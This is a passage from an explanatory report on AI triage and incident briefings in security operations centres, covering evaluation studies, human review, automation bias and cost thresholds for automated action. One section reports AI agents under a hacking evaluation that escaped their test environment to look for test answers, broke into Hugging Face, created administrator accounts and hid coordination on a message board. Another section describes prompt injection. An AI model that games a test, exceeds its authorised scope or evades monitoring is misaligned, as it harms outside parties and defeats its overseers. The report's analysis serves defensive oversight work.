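Links let a reader compare a sentence with the original record. Software can do part of this comparison by checking that the cited line exists and contains the same times, accounts and machines as the sentence. This would catch the invented deletion in the payroll briefing, because no line mentions antivirus software. It would also catch the wrong order if the program compared the times of lines 4 and 6.

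The guess about Ms Shaw is harder to catch. The model could accurately cite line 1 for the email and line 2 for the start of the attack, but the log doesn't support the connection between them. A reader who clicks on both links and finds real records may trust the guess more. The briefing could mark such connections separately, for example by labelling them "inferred" and listing what evidence would be needed to confirm them.

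Readers can't find an omission by following links, because a missing sentence has no link. A program can help by listing important log lines that no sentence cites. In the payroll case, that list would contain only line 5. Phan and colleagues use a related measure, the share of facts in the evidence that appear in the report. With thousands of log lines, somebody would first have to decide which kinds are important, such as successful administrator logins from an infected machine. The list can't include records the software never collected.

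### A second model as checker

A checker can compare a briefing with its evidence or judge the briefing without it. DeepFaith's checking program uses the evidence, but it accepts any report in which at least 80% of claims have support. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, which could mean that one claim in six is unsupported.

The payroll briefing would fail with a score of 63%. If a rewrite removed the sentence about antivirus software and the word "then" before "failed", five of the remaining six claims would have support, and the briefing would pass with 83%. It would still state the guess about Ms Shaw as fact and omit the attacker's login to the payroll server. A SOC could instead require support for every claim, which would mean more rewrites, or hold back any briefing with an unsupported claim about which systems the attacker reached.

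Okada and colleagues tested a model that grades a report without access to the logs. Their system, MESSALA, turns what practitioners wanted from a report into a checklist, with questions such as whether the report explains the cause of the alert. The model grades each item from an overall reading, then breaks the item into points specific to that report and looks for them in the text. It combines the two results into a score from 1 to 5, with comments.

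The researchers compared these scores with human grades on 755 checklist items from 50 reports. Forty came from real SOCs that monitor factories, buildings and office systems, and a language model wrote the other ten. In a separate test, they damaged 44 good reports, for example by removing the reasons for a conclusion, and checked whether the model's comments identified the damage. The table compares MESSALA with a simple prompt that uses the same checklist. The first two rows are for GPT-4.1 mini, the model with the highest correlation.

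| Measure | Simple prompt | MESSALA |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human grades (1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Typical difference from human grades, in points | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Defects clearly identified | 16 of 44 | 29 of 44 |
| Defects partly identified | 15 of 44 | 9 of 44 |
| Defects missed | 13 of 44 | 6 of 44 |

The simple prompt ranked the answers almost as well as MESSALA but tended to grade too generously. MESSALA was mainly better at explaining what was wrong. The paper's figure of 86.4% for identified defects includes partial identifications, and MESSALA clearly identified only 66%. All 44 reports contained defects, so the test didn't measure how often MESSALA would report defects in a good one.

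The human grades are an imperfect standard too. During the checklist's development, two experienced raters agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for only a little over 60% of items. According to the paper, two of its authors processed 30 of the 50 reports, so some of the human grades may be their own.

Three practitioners rated MESSALA's feedback as more useful and specific than the simple prompt's, but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.0 out of 5). One complained that it overemphasised minor issues. A language model that rated the feedback gave MESSALA the higher score for accuracy. Three people are too few to settle which rating is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on models alone to evaluate other models' reviews.

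None of this tests whether a briefing matches the logs. The defects were mostly missing reasons, comparisons, context or recommendations, and in the paper's detailed example, the researchers kept the recorded facts intact. A grader without the logs can't tell that antivirus software never deleted the file. It might point out that the payroll briefing doesn't explain how anyone knows Ms Shaw opened the spreadsheet, or that it doesn't recommend what to do about payroll. Either comment could lead an analyst to check the log.

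All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study is weaker evidence about reports on successful attacks. MESSALA took 196 seconds and about four US cents to assess a typical report on ten items, while a manager in the researchers' own SOC took more than 30 minutes on average to give feedback. A team could use such a grader to improve a draft's reasoning and layout, provided that something else checks the facts.

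Nirujan and colleagues took a third approach and trained models to detect errors in bug-report summaries. The best model's F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers, were 0.89 for deciding whether a summary contained an error and 0.83 for locating the section with the error. However, the researchers had inserted the errors artificially, and real ones may be less obvious. A SOC that wanted a similar detector would need examples of mistakes from its own briefings, which it could collect by saving the model's drafts and the analysts' corrections.

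### A person's edit

An analyst can correct mistakes that none of these tools can detect, because she may know things that aren't in the logs. She might know that the company hired penetration testers that week, or that the backup administrator account can open every employee's bank details. She can also change "the attack began when Ms Shaw opened a spreadsheet" to "we suspect the emailed spreadsheet", because she knows which questions the team hasn't answered yet.

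How much she catches depends on what she checks the draft against. If she reads only the briefing, she can improve its wording and question implausible claims, but the four mistakes in the payroll case are all plausible. If she follows its links, she will find that the deletion has no support. To find the login that the briefing omits, she has to search the payroll server's records herself, even though the briefing implies that the attacker never got in. Readers tend to accept a well-written draft, which makes that search less likely.

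Google's figure suggests that drafting with AI cuts an hour's work to between 29 and 40 minutes, but that saving disappears if the analyst then spends half an hour repeating the investigation. She could instead concentrate on the claims that affect the head of IT's decision: which systems the attacker reached, when the containment took effect, and what the team still doesn't know. In the payroll case, a search for successful logins from the accounts laptop would take a few minutes and reveal the omission before he decided.

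## What a human reviewer adds

In the payroll case, the analyst finds the missing login only if she searches the server's records herself. A vendor can claim to keep a "human in the loop" even if nobody does this. How much a reviewer adds depends on when she gets involved, what evidence she sees, and whether she can still change the outcome.

### Approval, supervision, later review and nominal review

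Software that needs approval proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. *SENTINEL-RL*, for example, requires approval before its responder wipes data. Approval can prevent a mistake, but the attacker keeps working while the request waits. If the spreadsheet alert at 02:14 is a real attack, and the only person who can approve isolating the laptop starts work at 08:00, the attacker has almost six hours.

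Under supervision, the software acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The supervisor needs a prompt warning, a stop control that works and the authority to use it without first finding a manager.

A person can review an action after the AI has completed it. Blackpoint's identity agent, for example, notifies the analysts only after it has suspended the account. Reviewing afterwards suits an action that the analyst can reverse, but it doesn't help with a wrongly closed alert unless somebody happens to pick that alert for review.

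Nominal review looks like one of the other three kinds of review in the records, but the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to disagree. An analyst who has to confirm 600 verdicts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, which is enough to read a summary and click a button. If the software gets 5% of its verdicts wrong and she approves everything, she misses about 30 errors, and the audit log still records 600 human approvals. A manager could test whether the review is real by checking which logs the analyst opened and how often she disagreed with the software.

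### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead an analyst to act on a wrong verdict, for example by isolating a healthy server, or to miss an attack because the software did not flag it. Undue distrust is the tendency to reject or redo work that the machine did correctly. The same analyst may show both, for example if she ignores a detection rule that has annoyed her for months but trusts a well-written summary.

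A SOC can measure both tendencies. Let *p* be the share of the software's verdicts that are right, *a* the share of wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts, and *d* the share of right verdicts that she overturns. If every verdict is either "malicious" or "benign", overturning a wrong one makes it right, and the accuracy after review is:

accuracy = *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and the analyst accepts 60% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy after review is then 92.25%, lower than the software's accuracy alone, because in every 100 verdicts she corrects 2 errors but introduces nearly 5. To avoid lowering accuracy, she could overturn no more than about 2% of the correct verdicts.

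Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed attack and a needless investigation, so this doesn't prove that the review is worthless. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the system closed 9,410, of which 5 came from attacks. An analyst who accepts 60% of the wrong closures would catch the other 2. If she spends three minutes on each closure and overturns 2% of the correct ones, her checks take about 470 hours and create 188 needless investigations, which take another 63 hours at 20 minutes each. A SOC might be willing to spend 533 hours to catch two serious intrusions, but it could probably find a better use for the time.

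### Why a reader of the briefing is not an independent check

A second check catches more attacks only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose a triage system misses 5% of attack alerts, and an analyst who investigates from scratch misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the analyst instead reads the system's explanation of why each alert is harmless, and accepts nine in ten of the wrong explanations, together they miss 4.5%, only a tenth fewer than the system misses alone.

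In the payroll case, the briefing mentions a failed login but omits the successful one. The model might have written the same text if the attacker had never got in, so a reader who has only that text can't tell which happened, however careful she is. Unless she knows something that isn't in the logs, she depends on the evidence the software shows her.

The Judge in AIDA, the multi-agent triage system, had the same problem when it accepted a wrong closure after a failed search. A person reviewing the same ledger would have had little reason to decide differently.

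Investigating from scratch doesn't guarantee independence either. Some attacks leave so few traces that both the software and the analyst will miss them, which makes the 1% in the example optimistic. But if the analyst runs her own search, she can at least make different mistakes from the software's. A SOC could show her the alert and the logs first, have her record a provisional verdict, and only then reveal the software's. That takes as long as an ordinary investigation, so a SOC could do this only for a sample of cases or for the most consequential decisions.

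### Why trials need to include wrong advice

Microsoft ran randomised trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, comparing analysts who had the assistant with analysts who didn't. Random assignment stops more capable analysts from choosing the tool and making it look better. It doesn't remove the advantage a seller has when it also chooses the tasks and measures. The trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models available to such products have changed so much.

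Even the results of an independent trial can be misleading if they include only an average. In this invented example, the assistant gives the right verdict on 90% of the alerts.

| Alerts | Share of alerts | Analysts correct without AI | Analysts correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice is right | 90% | 82% | 95% |
| The AI's advice is wrong | 10% | 62% | 40% |
| All alerts | 100% | 80% | 89.5% |

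The trial would correctly show that accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points, but not that analysts did much worse on the alerts where they most needed to disagree with the assistant, or that the assistant alone, at 90%, was slightly more accurate than the analysts who used it.

The column without AI shows that analysts find the second group of alerts harder even when they work alone, so only the fall from 62% to 40% is a result of the bad advice. A reader who saw only the 40% would also blame the assistant for the effect of the harder alerts.

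The share of wrong advice may also change after the trial. If attackers learn what kind of activity the assistant mistakes for routine work, they will do more of it. At the accuracy rates in the table, the assistant does more harm than good once its advice is wrong on more than about 37% of alerts. A SOC could test how its own analysts would cope by planting some wrong verdicts in a training exercise, giving another group the same alerts without advice, and comparing the two groups.

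### What analysts say about the tools

Field studies can show which tasks analysts hand over to AI and what worries them, but not how often they accept a wrong verdict. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. All 25 worked in a SOC and had used language models.

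The participants named 15 uses for language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work, such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They complained that the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the organisation. However, they blamed these problems less on the models than on SOCs that weren't ready to use them and people who would rely on them too much.

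As the participants handed more work to the models, their concern shifted from false positives, the usual complaint in a SOC, to missed attacks. The interviews may have strengthened this finding, because over-reliance was one of five risks that the researchers defined and asked participants to rate. The definition mentioned "excessive dependence" on a model's output, which few security professionals would call harmless. However, the participants also kept raising prompt injection, which wasn't on the list. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a log entry. If a planted instruction leads the model to describe an attack as routine maintenance, an analyst who reads only that description is misled.

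Despite these worries, the participants were very willing to adopt the models, partly because competitive pressure left them few alternatives. A team that adopts a tool to keep up with competitors may be reluctant to spend the saved hours checking it.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts in which practitioners discussed language models with one another between December 2022 and September 2025. The posters mostly described the models as decision support. They less often described triage systems with a person in the loop, and rarely gave a model full control of a response. They limited the models' autonomy partly because the output was unreliable and checking it took work.

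The posters also tended to discuss general models such as ChatGPT for tasks that an analyst directs and can easily verify, such as writing a script. They mentioned security-specific products more often in connection with autonomous triage and response, where an outsider would find a mistake hardest to see.

The study measures what people chose to post. Nath and colleagues couldn't verify anyone's job, and 863 of the 892 posts came from one forum, so the proportions don't show how many SOCs use each tool. The latest posts are also a year old, and products have changed since.

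The researchers' own method is a small example of human review. GPT-4.1 mini sorted 1,310 discussion threads by relevance and marked 80 as relevant. The researchers read all 80 and rejected 4. They also checked a random 50 of the 1,230 threads marked irrelevant and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the model could still have wrongly excluded almost 6% of those threads, or about 70, nearly as many as the study used. The real number is probably much smaller, because an earlier check of 100 random threads also found no misses. A SOC that reads every escalated alert but only a few closed ones faces the same uncertainty, and the alerts it misses could be attacks.

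A 2025 study by Singh and colleagues examined the questions that analysts asked a language model at one organisation that monitors security for others. According to Thurner and colleagues, 31% of the queries involved understanding a command. In the spreadsheet example, the night analyst might paste in the PowerShell command and ask what it does. She would still give the verdict herself, and no decision would be recorded as the model's. But an answer that the command only fetches exchange rates may determine her verdict. Automation bias can therefore affect triage even in a SOC that does not let software close alerts.

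### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for answers to the test. Both companies later published accounts, so readers can follow the warnings on each side.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside its research network | Responders trace the activity to a security evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
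| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert after agents overload an internal software server | Responders find signs of an administrator-level compromise and take the server offline. Evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's security tools produce signals during the break-in | Hugging Face cuts the attacker off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
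| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on 20 July they find evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. A Reuters account, published by Republic World as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, differs slightly, putting the companies' first communication about the hack on or around 20 July. Both can be right, because on 17 July OpenAI was asking as a possible victim and didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. Both accounts agree that OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it.

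### AI triage at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first noticed the attack through AI. A language model triages its security data to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. This is one of the few public cases in which AI triage helped catch a serious intrusion on a working network.

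Hugging Face published a later, less flattering account on 27 July, the detailed timeline *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary by the Italian site noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals, but the alerts weren't given the severity they deserved and nothing connected them during the attack.

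The two accounts may describe different moments. The software may have connected the signals, but too late to stop most of the damage. The disclosure doesn't give the time the AI triage flagged the attack, so we can't tell how long the warning took to appear or how long a person then took to respond.

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a bad time for any alert that needed a human reviewer. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, about 58 hours later, which is roughly how long Capita took to quarantine its first infected device. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

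That change fixes a slow notification, but it can't help if the software again rates the alerts' severity too low, because only severe alerts trigger a page.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI's alert of 27 June worked better than Hugging Face's later alerts seem to have. The tool detected the scanning and the alert reached people, who investigated and correctly traced the scanning to an evaluation called ExploitGym. They also discovered that the agents were using an internal software server as a message board. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

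OpenAI's account of that day doesn't give their reasons. A plausible one is that the activity had a known and legitimate owner. Analysts at the Illinois computing center rightly dismissed millions of alerts because they came from authorised testers, and an evaluation of hacking skills will produce traffic that looks like hacking. But this evaluation was authorised only for attacks on its test targets, not on the network around them. The responders had identified the source correctly, but that didn't establish whether it was staying within those limits.

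The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight".

If OpenAI had stopped that one run in June, repaired the server and started again, the break-in at Hugging Face might still have happened. The events that led to it began on 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, and depended on a different, previously unknown flaw. A longer pause to find out why the agents were communicating might have made more difference. An earlier stop could at least have shortened the period from 26 June to 4 July in which agents had administrator control of the server.

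OpenAI had further chances to see the pattern. An internal team had observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, responders treated the server compromise as a security incident and repaired it within hours, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. People in the company had the relevant facts, but these hadn't reached those who could act on all of them together. In the US standards institute's terms, staff escalated the June alert by investigating it but did not elevate it to leadership.

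The alert of 19 July led to a much stronger response, but it also shows how long people can take to respond. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and nearly five hours later, at 16:48, an agent was still able to create a new administrator account on OpenAI's server. During the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### Changing the default

OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that examines models' written reasoning and actions and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, the company now expects them to pause the activity.

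On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops an evaluation unless someone can show there is no problem. The responder no longer has to be confident that something is wrong before interrupting a colleague's work, which was a lot to ask of someone on call on a Saturday.

OpenAI is also working on software that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the right to pause an activity. A post-mortem for security chiefs covers similar topics, including named human owners for AI agents and shutdown authority granted in advance, according to the web page for SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems.

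Half an hour is little time for a person to decide, but these agents can do a lot in it. On 11 July, credentials from Hugging Face's production systems were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of internal data. A responder paged at that first disclosure who took the full half hour to decide would have been too late to stop the credentials from being posted. The rule can therefore protect an outside company only if the monitoring picks up an earlier sign.

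OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company tested this on a known incident after studying what to look for, and the result would be more convincing if it also reported how many false alarms the monitoring raises in an ordinary week. Responders who must pause a run every time they are unsure may start to talk themselves out of their doubts. The June alert also shows that a page guarantees only that somebody will look at the flagged activity.

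### How AI agents reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the intruder took between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to an extract from its timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A person who spent one minute on each action would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

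The company instead used analysis agents built on a language model to examine the log together with records from its own platform. The agents put the events in order, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

In this case, more direct access to the evidence would not have been enough for a human reviewer, because the attacker had encoded much of its traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the encoding key. An analyst who distrusted the AI's account and searched the raw logs by hand could have ended up with a less complete list.

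The first models that Hugging Face tried, which were Claude Opus and Fable according to noze, refused to help. The analysis required sending large numbers of real attack commands to commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". GPT-5's policy errors in SIABench had the same cause, but those occurred in training exercises, whereas Hugging Face was dealing with a live incident.

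Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet such a model before they need one, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A team that does this should include the backup model in its accuracy tests.

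Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for the reconstruction. One of the people who wrote the post-mortem for security chiefs warns, on SANS's course page, that an AI attacker can inadvertently fabricate large amounts of evidence. An agent may log a success that never happened, and a second model may then include it in the history of the attack. The writer recommends rebuilding machines from copies known to be clean, because that works even if the reconstructed history is wrong. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines.

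The best check on the reconstruction came from another company's investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. Because the two teams had started from different logs and alerts, their agreement is much stronger evidence than a second reader's approval of either company's report.

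### Classification, notification and judgement

The warnings in this case failed at different points. At Hugging Face, tools recorded signs of the attack but rated them too low, which is a classification error. The company's new weekend paging suggests that notification was also slow. At OpenAI on 27 June, the software raised an alert and people received it. The error, if there was one, was the judgement that the run could continue.

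A response needs all three steps. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, all three work about 73% of the time. Improving classification alone to 99% raises that to only 80%, so a SOC that buys a much better model may see less improvement than it expected.

Each step also needs its own test. Staged attacks can show whether the software gives an alert the right verdict and severity. A drill at four on a Sunday morning can show whether the page wakes somebody who has the knowledge and authority to stop the activity. Judgement is harder to test, because the responders need a case that seems to have an innocent explanation. The June alert would make a good one, as long as nobody tells them how it ended.

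## Deciding when to close, act or ask a person

A SOC can let software close an alert, start a mitigation, or ask a person. Neither the usual argument for letting the software decide nor the one for always requiring approval holds for every alert, though both have true premises.

### The argument for autonomy

The case for letting software close alerts and start mitigations by itself has three premises:

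1. Attackers can do serious damage before a person responds.
2. Analysts never investigate most alerts, so the alternative to software is often nobody.
3. Software makes no more mistakes than the tired analysts who would otherwise decide.

There is good evidence that attackers are fast. Those who attacked Capita reached a second machine in about four and a half hours, and Microsoft describes ransomware that encrypts thousands of devices in under five minutes. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate warns that AI is also shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in attacks. This speed is a reason to act on alerts quickly but not to close them quickly, because closing an alert saves an analyst's time without stopping an attacker.

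*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation software and so benefits from the findings. The survey found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. If an analyst would never have read an alert, any attack that even mediocre software catches is a gain. However, this doesn't justify giving the software the alerts that analysts do read.

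An automated investigation can also be a poor one. In an article for The Hacker News, Prophet Security, another seller, says its product fully investigates every alert. The five simpler approaches in ALERT-BENCH also processed every alert, and each closed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

The claim about tired analysts has the least support. Prophet Security says its accuracy is consistently above 98% but doesn't say how it measured this. The SOC employees in Moosmann and colleagues' study decided correctly in 83% of cases, but on different alerts, so the two figures can't be compared.

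Canale compared two policies on the same 73 simulated attacks. In the first, a person reviewed every alert. In the second, the system closed alerts the model classified as benign, immediately isolated a machine or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 0.8 confidence, and sent the rest to a person.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews a day |
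|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 of 73 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| Automatic containment | 17 of 73 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against legitimate activity. For example, it isolated an engineer who was dealing with an outage. Canale describes a delay for the simulated reviewers but no error rate, so the comparison may overstate how well people perform.

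### The argument for mandatory approval

The opposing case has four premises:

1. Wrong actions can be very costly.
2. Software repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.
3. Attackers adapt to whatever defence they face.
4. Somebody has to answer for the outcome.

The cost of a wrong action depends on the action. Waiting for approval also has a cost, which the argument leaves out.

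Repeated mistakes are a serious problem, as the Entra lockouts showed. Analysts working separately would be unlikely to all lock out the wrong people on the same morning. But an approver helps only if she checks evidence other than what the software used, and automation bias makes that less likely. Limiting the number of automatic actions per hour also contains a burst of errors, without a person having to approve each action.

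Attackers can influence some of what a model reads, so it may make errors more often when someone is trying to mislead it than it does in a test. Attackers can also mislead an approver who reads only the model's summary. Some alerts should therefore reach a person however the model classifies them.

The premise about accountability is the hardest to dispute, because an organisation answers for its security failures, as Capita did when the ICO fined it. But a manager can answer for a policy without approving each action, as she already does for firewall rules. She can be responsible for who chose the thresholds, how they tested them and who monitors the results. This may be better accountability than holding an analyst responsible for 600 approvals they had no time to check.

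Having a person review every alert can also let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects 98.4% of attacks and assumes that an analyst correctly recognises 90% of the attacks she reviews. When she has time for only 12% of the alerts, 97.1% of attacks still lead to action. When she reviews every alert, this falls to 88.5% because she wrongly dismisses some real attacks, but the false-alarm rate also falls, from 12.6% to 0.7%. These figures are calculated from the assumed 90%, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it.

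### A rule with three answers

The premises that vary from alert to alert are about probabilities and costs, so a SOC can compare them directly. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the alert comes from an attack
- *R* be the cost of a review
- *M* be the cost of a missed attack
- *m* be the share of real attacks that the reviewer misses
- *D* be the cost of the delay while a real attack waits for review
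- *F* be the cost of a wrongful mitigation

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Close | *pM* |
| Ask | *R* + *p*(*mM* + *D*) |
| Act | (1 − *p*)*F* |

Closing an alert does harm only if it comes from an attack, and acting on it does harm only if the activity was legitimate. Asking a person always takes up a reviewer's time, and if the attack is real, it also delays the response and the reviewer might miss the attack.

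Closing is cheaper than asking when *pM* is less than *R* + *p*(*mM* + *D*). Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives the first threshold:

close when *p* < *R* / (*M*(1 − *m*) − *D*)

The denominator is the loss a review prevents minus the harm caused by waiting for it, averaged over real attacks. If this is zero or less, a review is never worthwhile, because the attack does its damage while the alert waits for review.

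Acting is cheaper than asking when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *R* + *p*(*mM* + *D*), which gives the second threshold:

act when *p* > (*F* − *R*) / (*F* + *mM* + *D*)

The SOC asks a person about everything in between. This is a version of Chow's rejection rule, a classic result on when a classifier should decline to decide. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use similar costs, including those of a reviewer who makes mistakes. They tested their method on 15 datasets from areas such as credit, fraud and medicine, but not on security alerts.

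### A worked example

In this invented case, a review costs $40, a missed attack costs $200,000, the reviewer misses 10% of attacks, and the delay for review costs $10,000 if the alert is a real attack. The software should close an alert if its probability of being an attack is below 40 / (180,000 − 10,000), or about 0.024% (roughly one in 4,250).

The threshold for acting rises with the cost of a mistaken action. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000, the software should isolate it when the probability is above 1,960 / 32,000, or about 6%. If wrongly isolating a production server costs $500,000, the probability has to be above 499,960 / 530,000, or about 94%.

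The table shows the expected cost of each decision at four probabilities.

| Probability of an attack | Close | Ask | Isolate the laptop | Isolate the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 | $43 | $2,000 | $499,950 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $340 | $1,980 | $495,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $6,040 | $1,600 | $400,000 |
| 97% | $194,000 | $29,140 | $60 | $15,000 |

At 20% confidence, the software should isolate the laptop immediately, even though it will be wrong four times in five. With the same evidence about the server, it should ask a person. A SOC that uses one confidence threshold for every action will be too cautious with some actions and not cautious enough with others.

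The closing threshold is far stricter than the standard CrowdStrike's analysts accepted, that 98% of closed detections should be benign. If delay still costs 5% as much as a missed attack, a closing threshold of 2% is right only when a missed attack costs about $2,350. That cost may be reasonable for an unwanted program on one computer, but not for ransomware.

### When reviewers are scarce or tired

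If analysts have free time, a review costs only their wages. If the queue is full, reviewing one alert means leaving another unread, so *R* rises to include the loss of whatever they would have found in it. A long queue also increases the delay cost *D*, and fatigue increases the miss rate *m*. The next table shows the same example with these figures changed.

| Situation | Close below | Isolate the laptop above | Isolate the server above |
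|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.024% | 6.1% | 94.3% |
| A review costs $400 | 0.24% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| The reviewer misses 40% of attacks | 0.036% | 2.1% | 84.7% |
| The delay costs $60,000 | 0.033% | 2.4% | 86.2% |
| All three | 0.67% | 1.1% | 78.1% |

Each change makes asking a person less worthwhile, so the software should close more alerts and also act on weaker evidence. With all three changes, there is almost no range left in which it should ask about a laptop. Closing and acting are no safer than before, and are preferable more often only because a review has become less useful by comparison.

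A SOC can match the workload to its staff by raising *R* until analysts can read all the alerts between the two thresholds. If a review in the original example cost more than about $1,700, asking about the laptop would never be the cheapest choice. The software would then act above *F* / (*F* + *M*), or about 1%, and close everything else.

Singh and colleagues give the same formula for two-way decisions. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a 40-person trial, left for future work, to test whether analysts make better decisions when shown confidence information that reflects the relative harm of such errors.

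### What the rule assumes

The rule is only as good as its inputs, and some of its simplifications matter a lot:

- **The probability is accurate.** The software has to tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance, on current alerts from this network. Calibration at that level is very hard to check, and thresholds drift.
- **The mitigation works.** If isolating a laptop fails to stop one attack in five, acting costs an extra 0.2*pM*.
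- **The reviewer never takes a wrongful action.** Suppose she isolates the server in 1% of harmless cases. Asking then costs up to $5,000 more per alert, and the closing threshold rises from 0.024% to about 2.9%.
- **Each alert stands alone.** Only about 0.008% of the Illinois alerts belonged to successful attacks, so at these costs the SOC should close an average alert unread. But nearly all of those attack alerts came from one break-in, and closing every one of them would have meant missing it. The rule works better on groups of related alerts than on single ones.
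- **Averages are enough.** A company that one bad breach could bankrupt should be more cautious than the expected costs suggest.

Nobody knows *M* precisely either, but a SOC can try a low and a high estimate. If both lead to the same decision, the exact number doesn't matter.

### Learning when to defer

Fixed thresholds treat every doubtful alert the same way, although analysts may judge some of them well and others no better than the software does. A method called learning to defer trains a system to choose between its own answer and a person's. One model makes the prediction, and another decides whether to rely on it.

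Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied this to alerts. They say that once most such systems are trained, the deferring model stops learning, so it may keep sending analysts the same kind of alert. Their version continues to learn from the analysts' answers:

1. A classifier gives the alert a priority, from critical to normal.
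2. The software compares the alert with a store of alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds a match, it uses the analyst's priority and stops.
3. Otherwise, a second model accepts the classifier's priority or defers to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority.
5. The second model learns from her answer through reinforcement learning, and the alert goes into the store.

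Jalalvand and colleagues report that the system was 13–16% more accurate than baseline models on critical alerts in one public dataset of network attacks, and 60–67% more accurate in another. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts in the first dataset. The results are promising, but the datasets date from 2015 and 2017, and a live SOC will have more ambiguous alerts and less consistent feedback.

The store of checked alerts is also a risk. If an analyst wrongly marks an attack alert as normal, every later match gets the same priority without review. Even a correct answer may be unsafe to reuse, since Tsegai and colleagues found attack and benign log lines that were almost identical. Stored answers should therefore expire, and the software shouldn't use them for critical machines.

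A deferral system also has to account for how many cases people can review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a system that divides each batch of fraud alerts among several reviewers with limited capacity. The same approach would suit a SOC whose night shift is smaller than its day shift.

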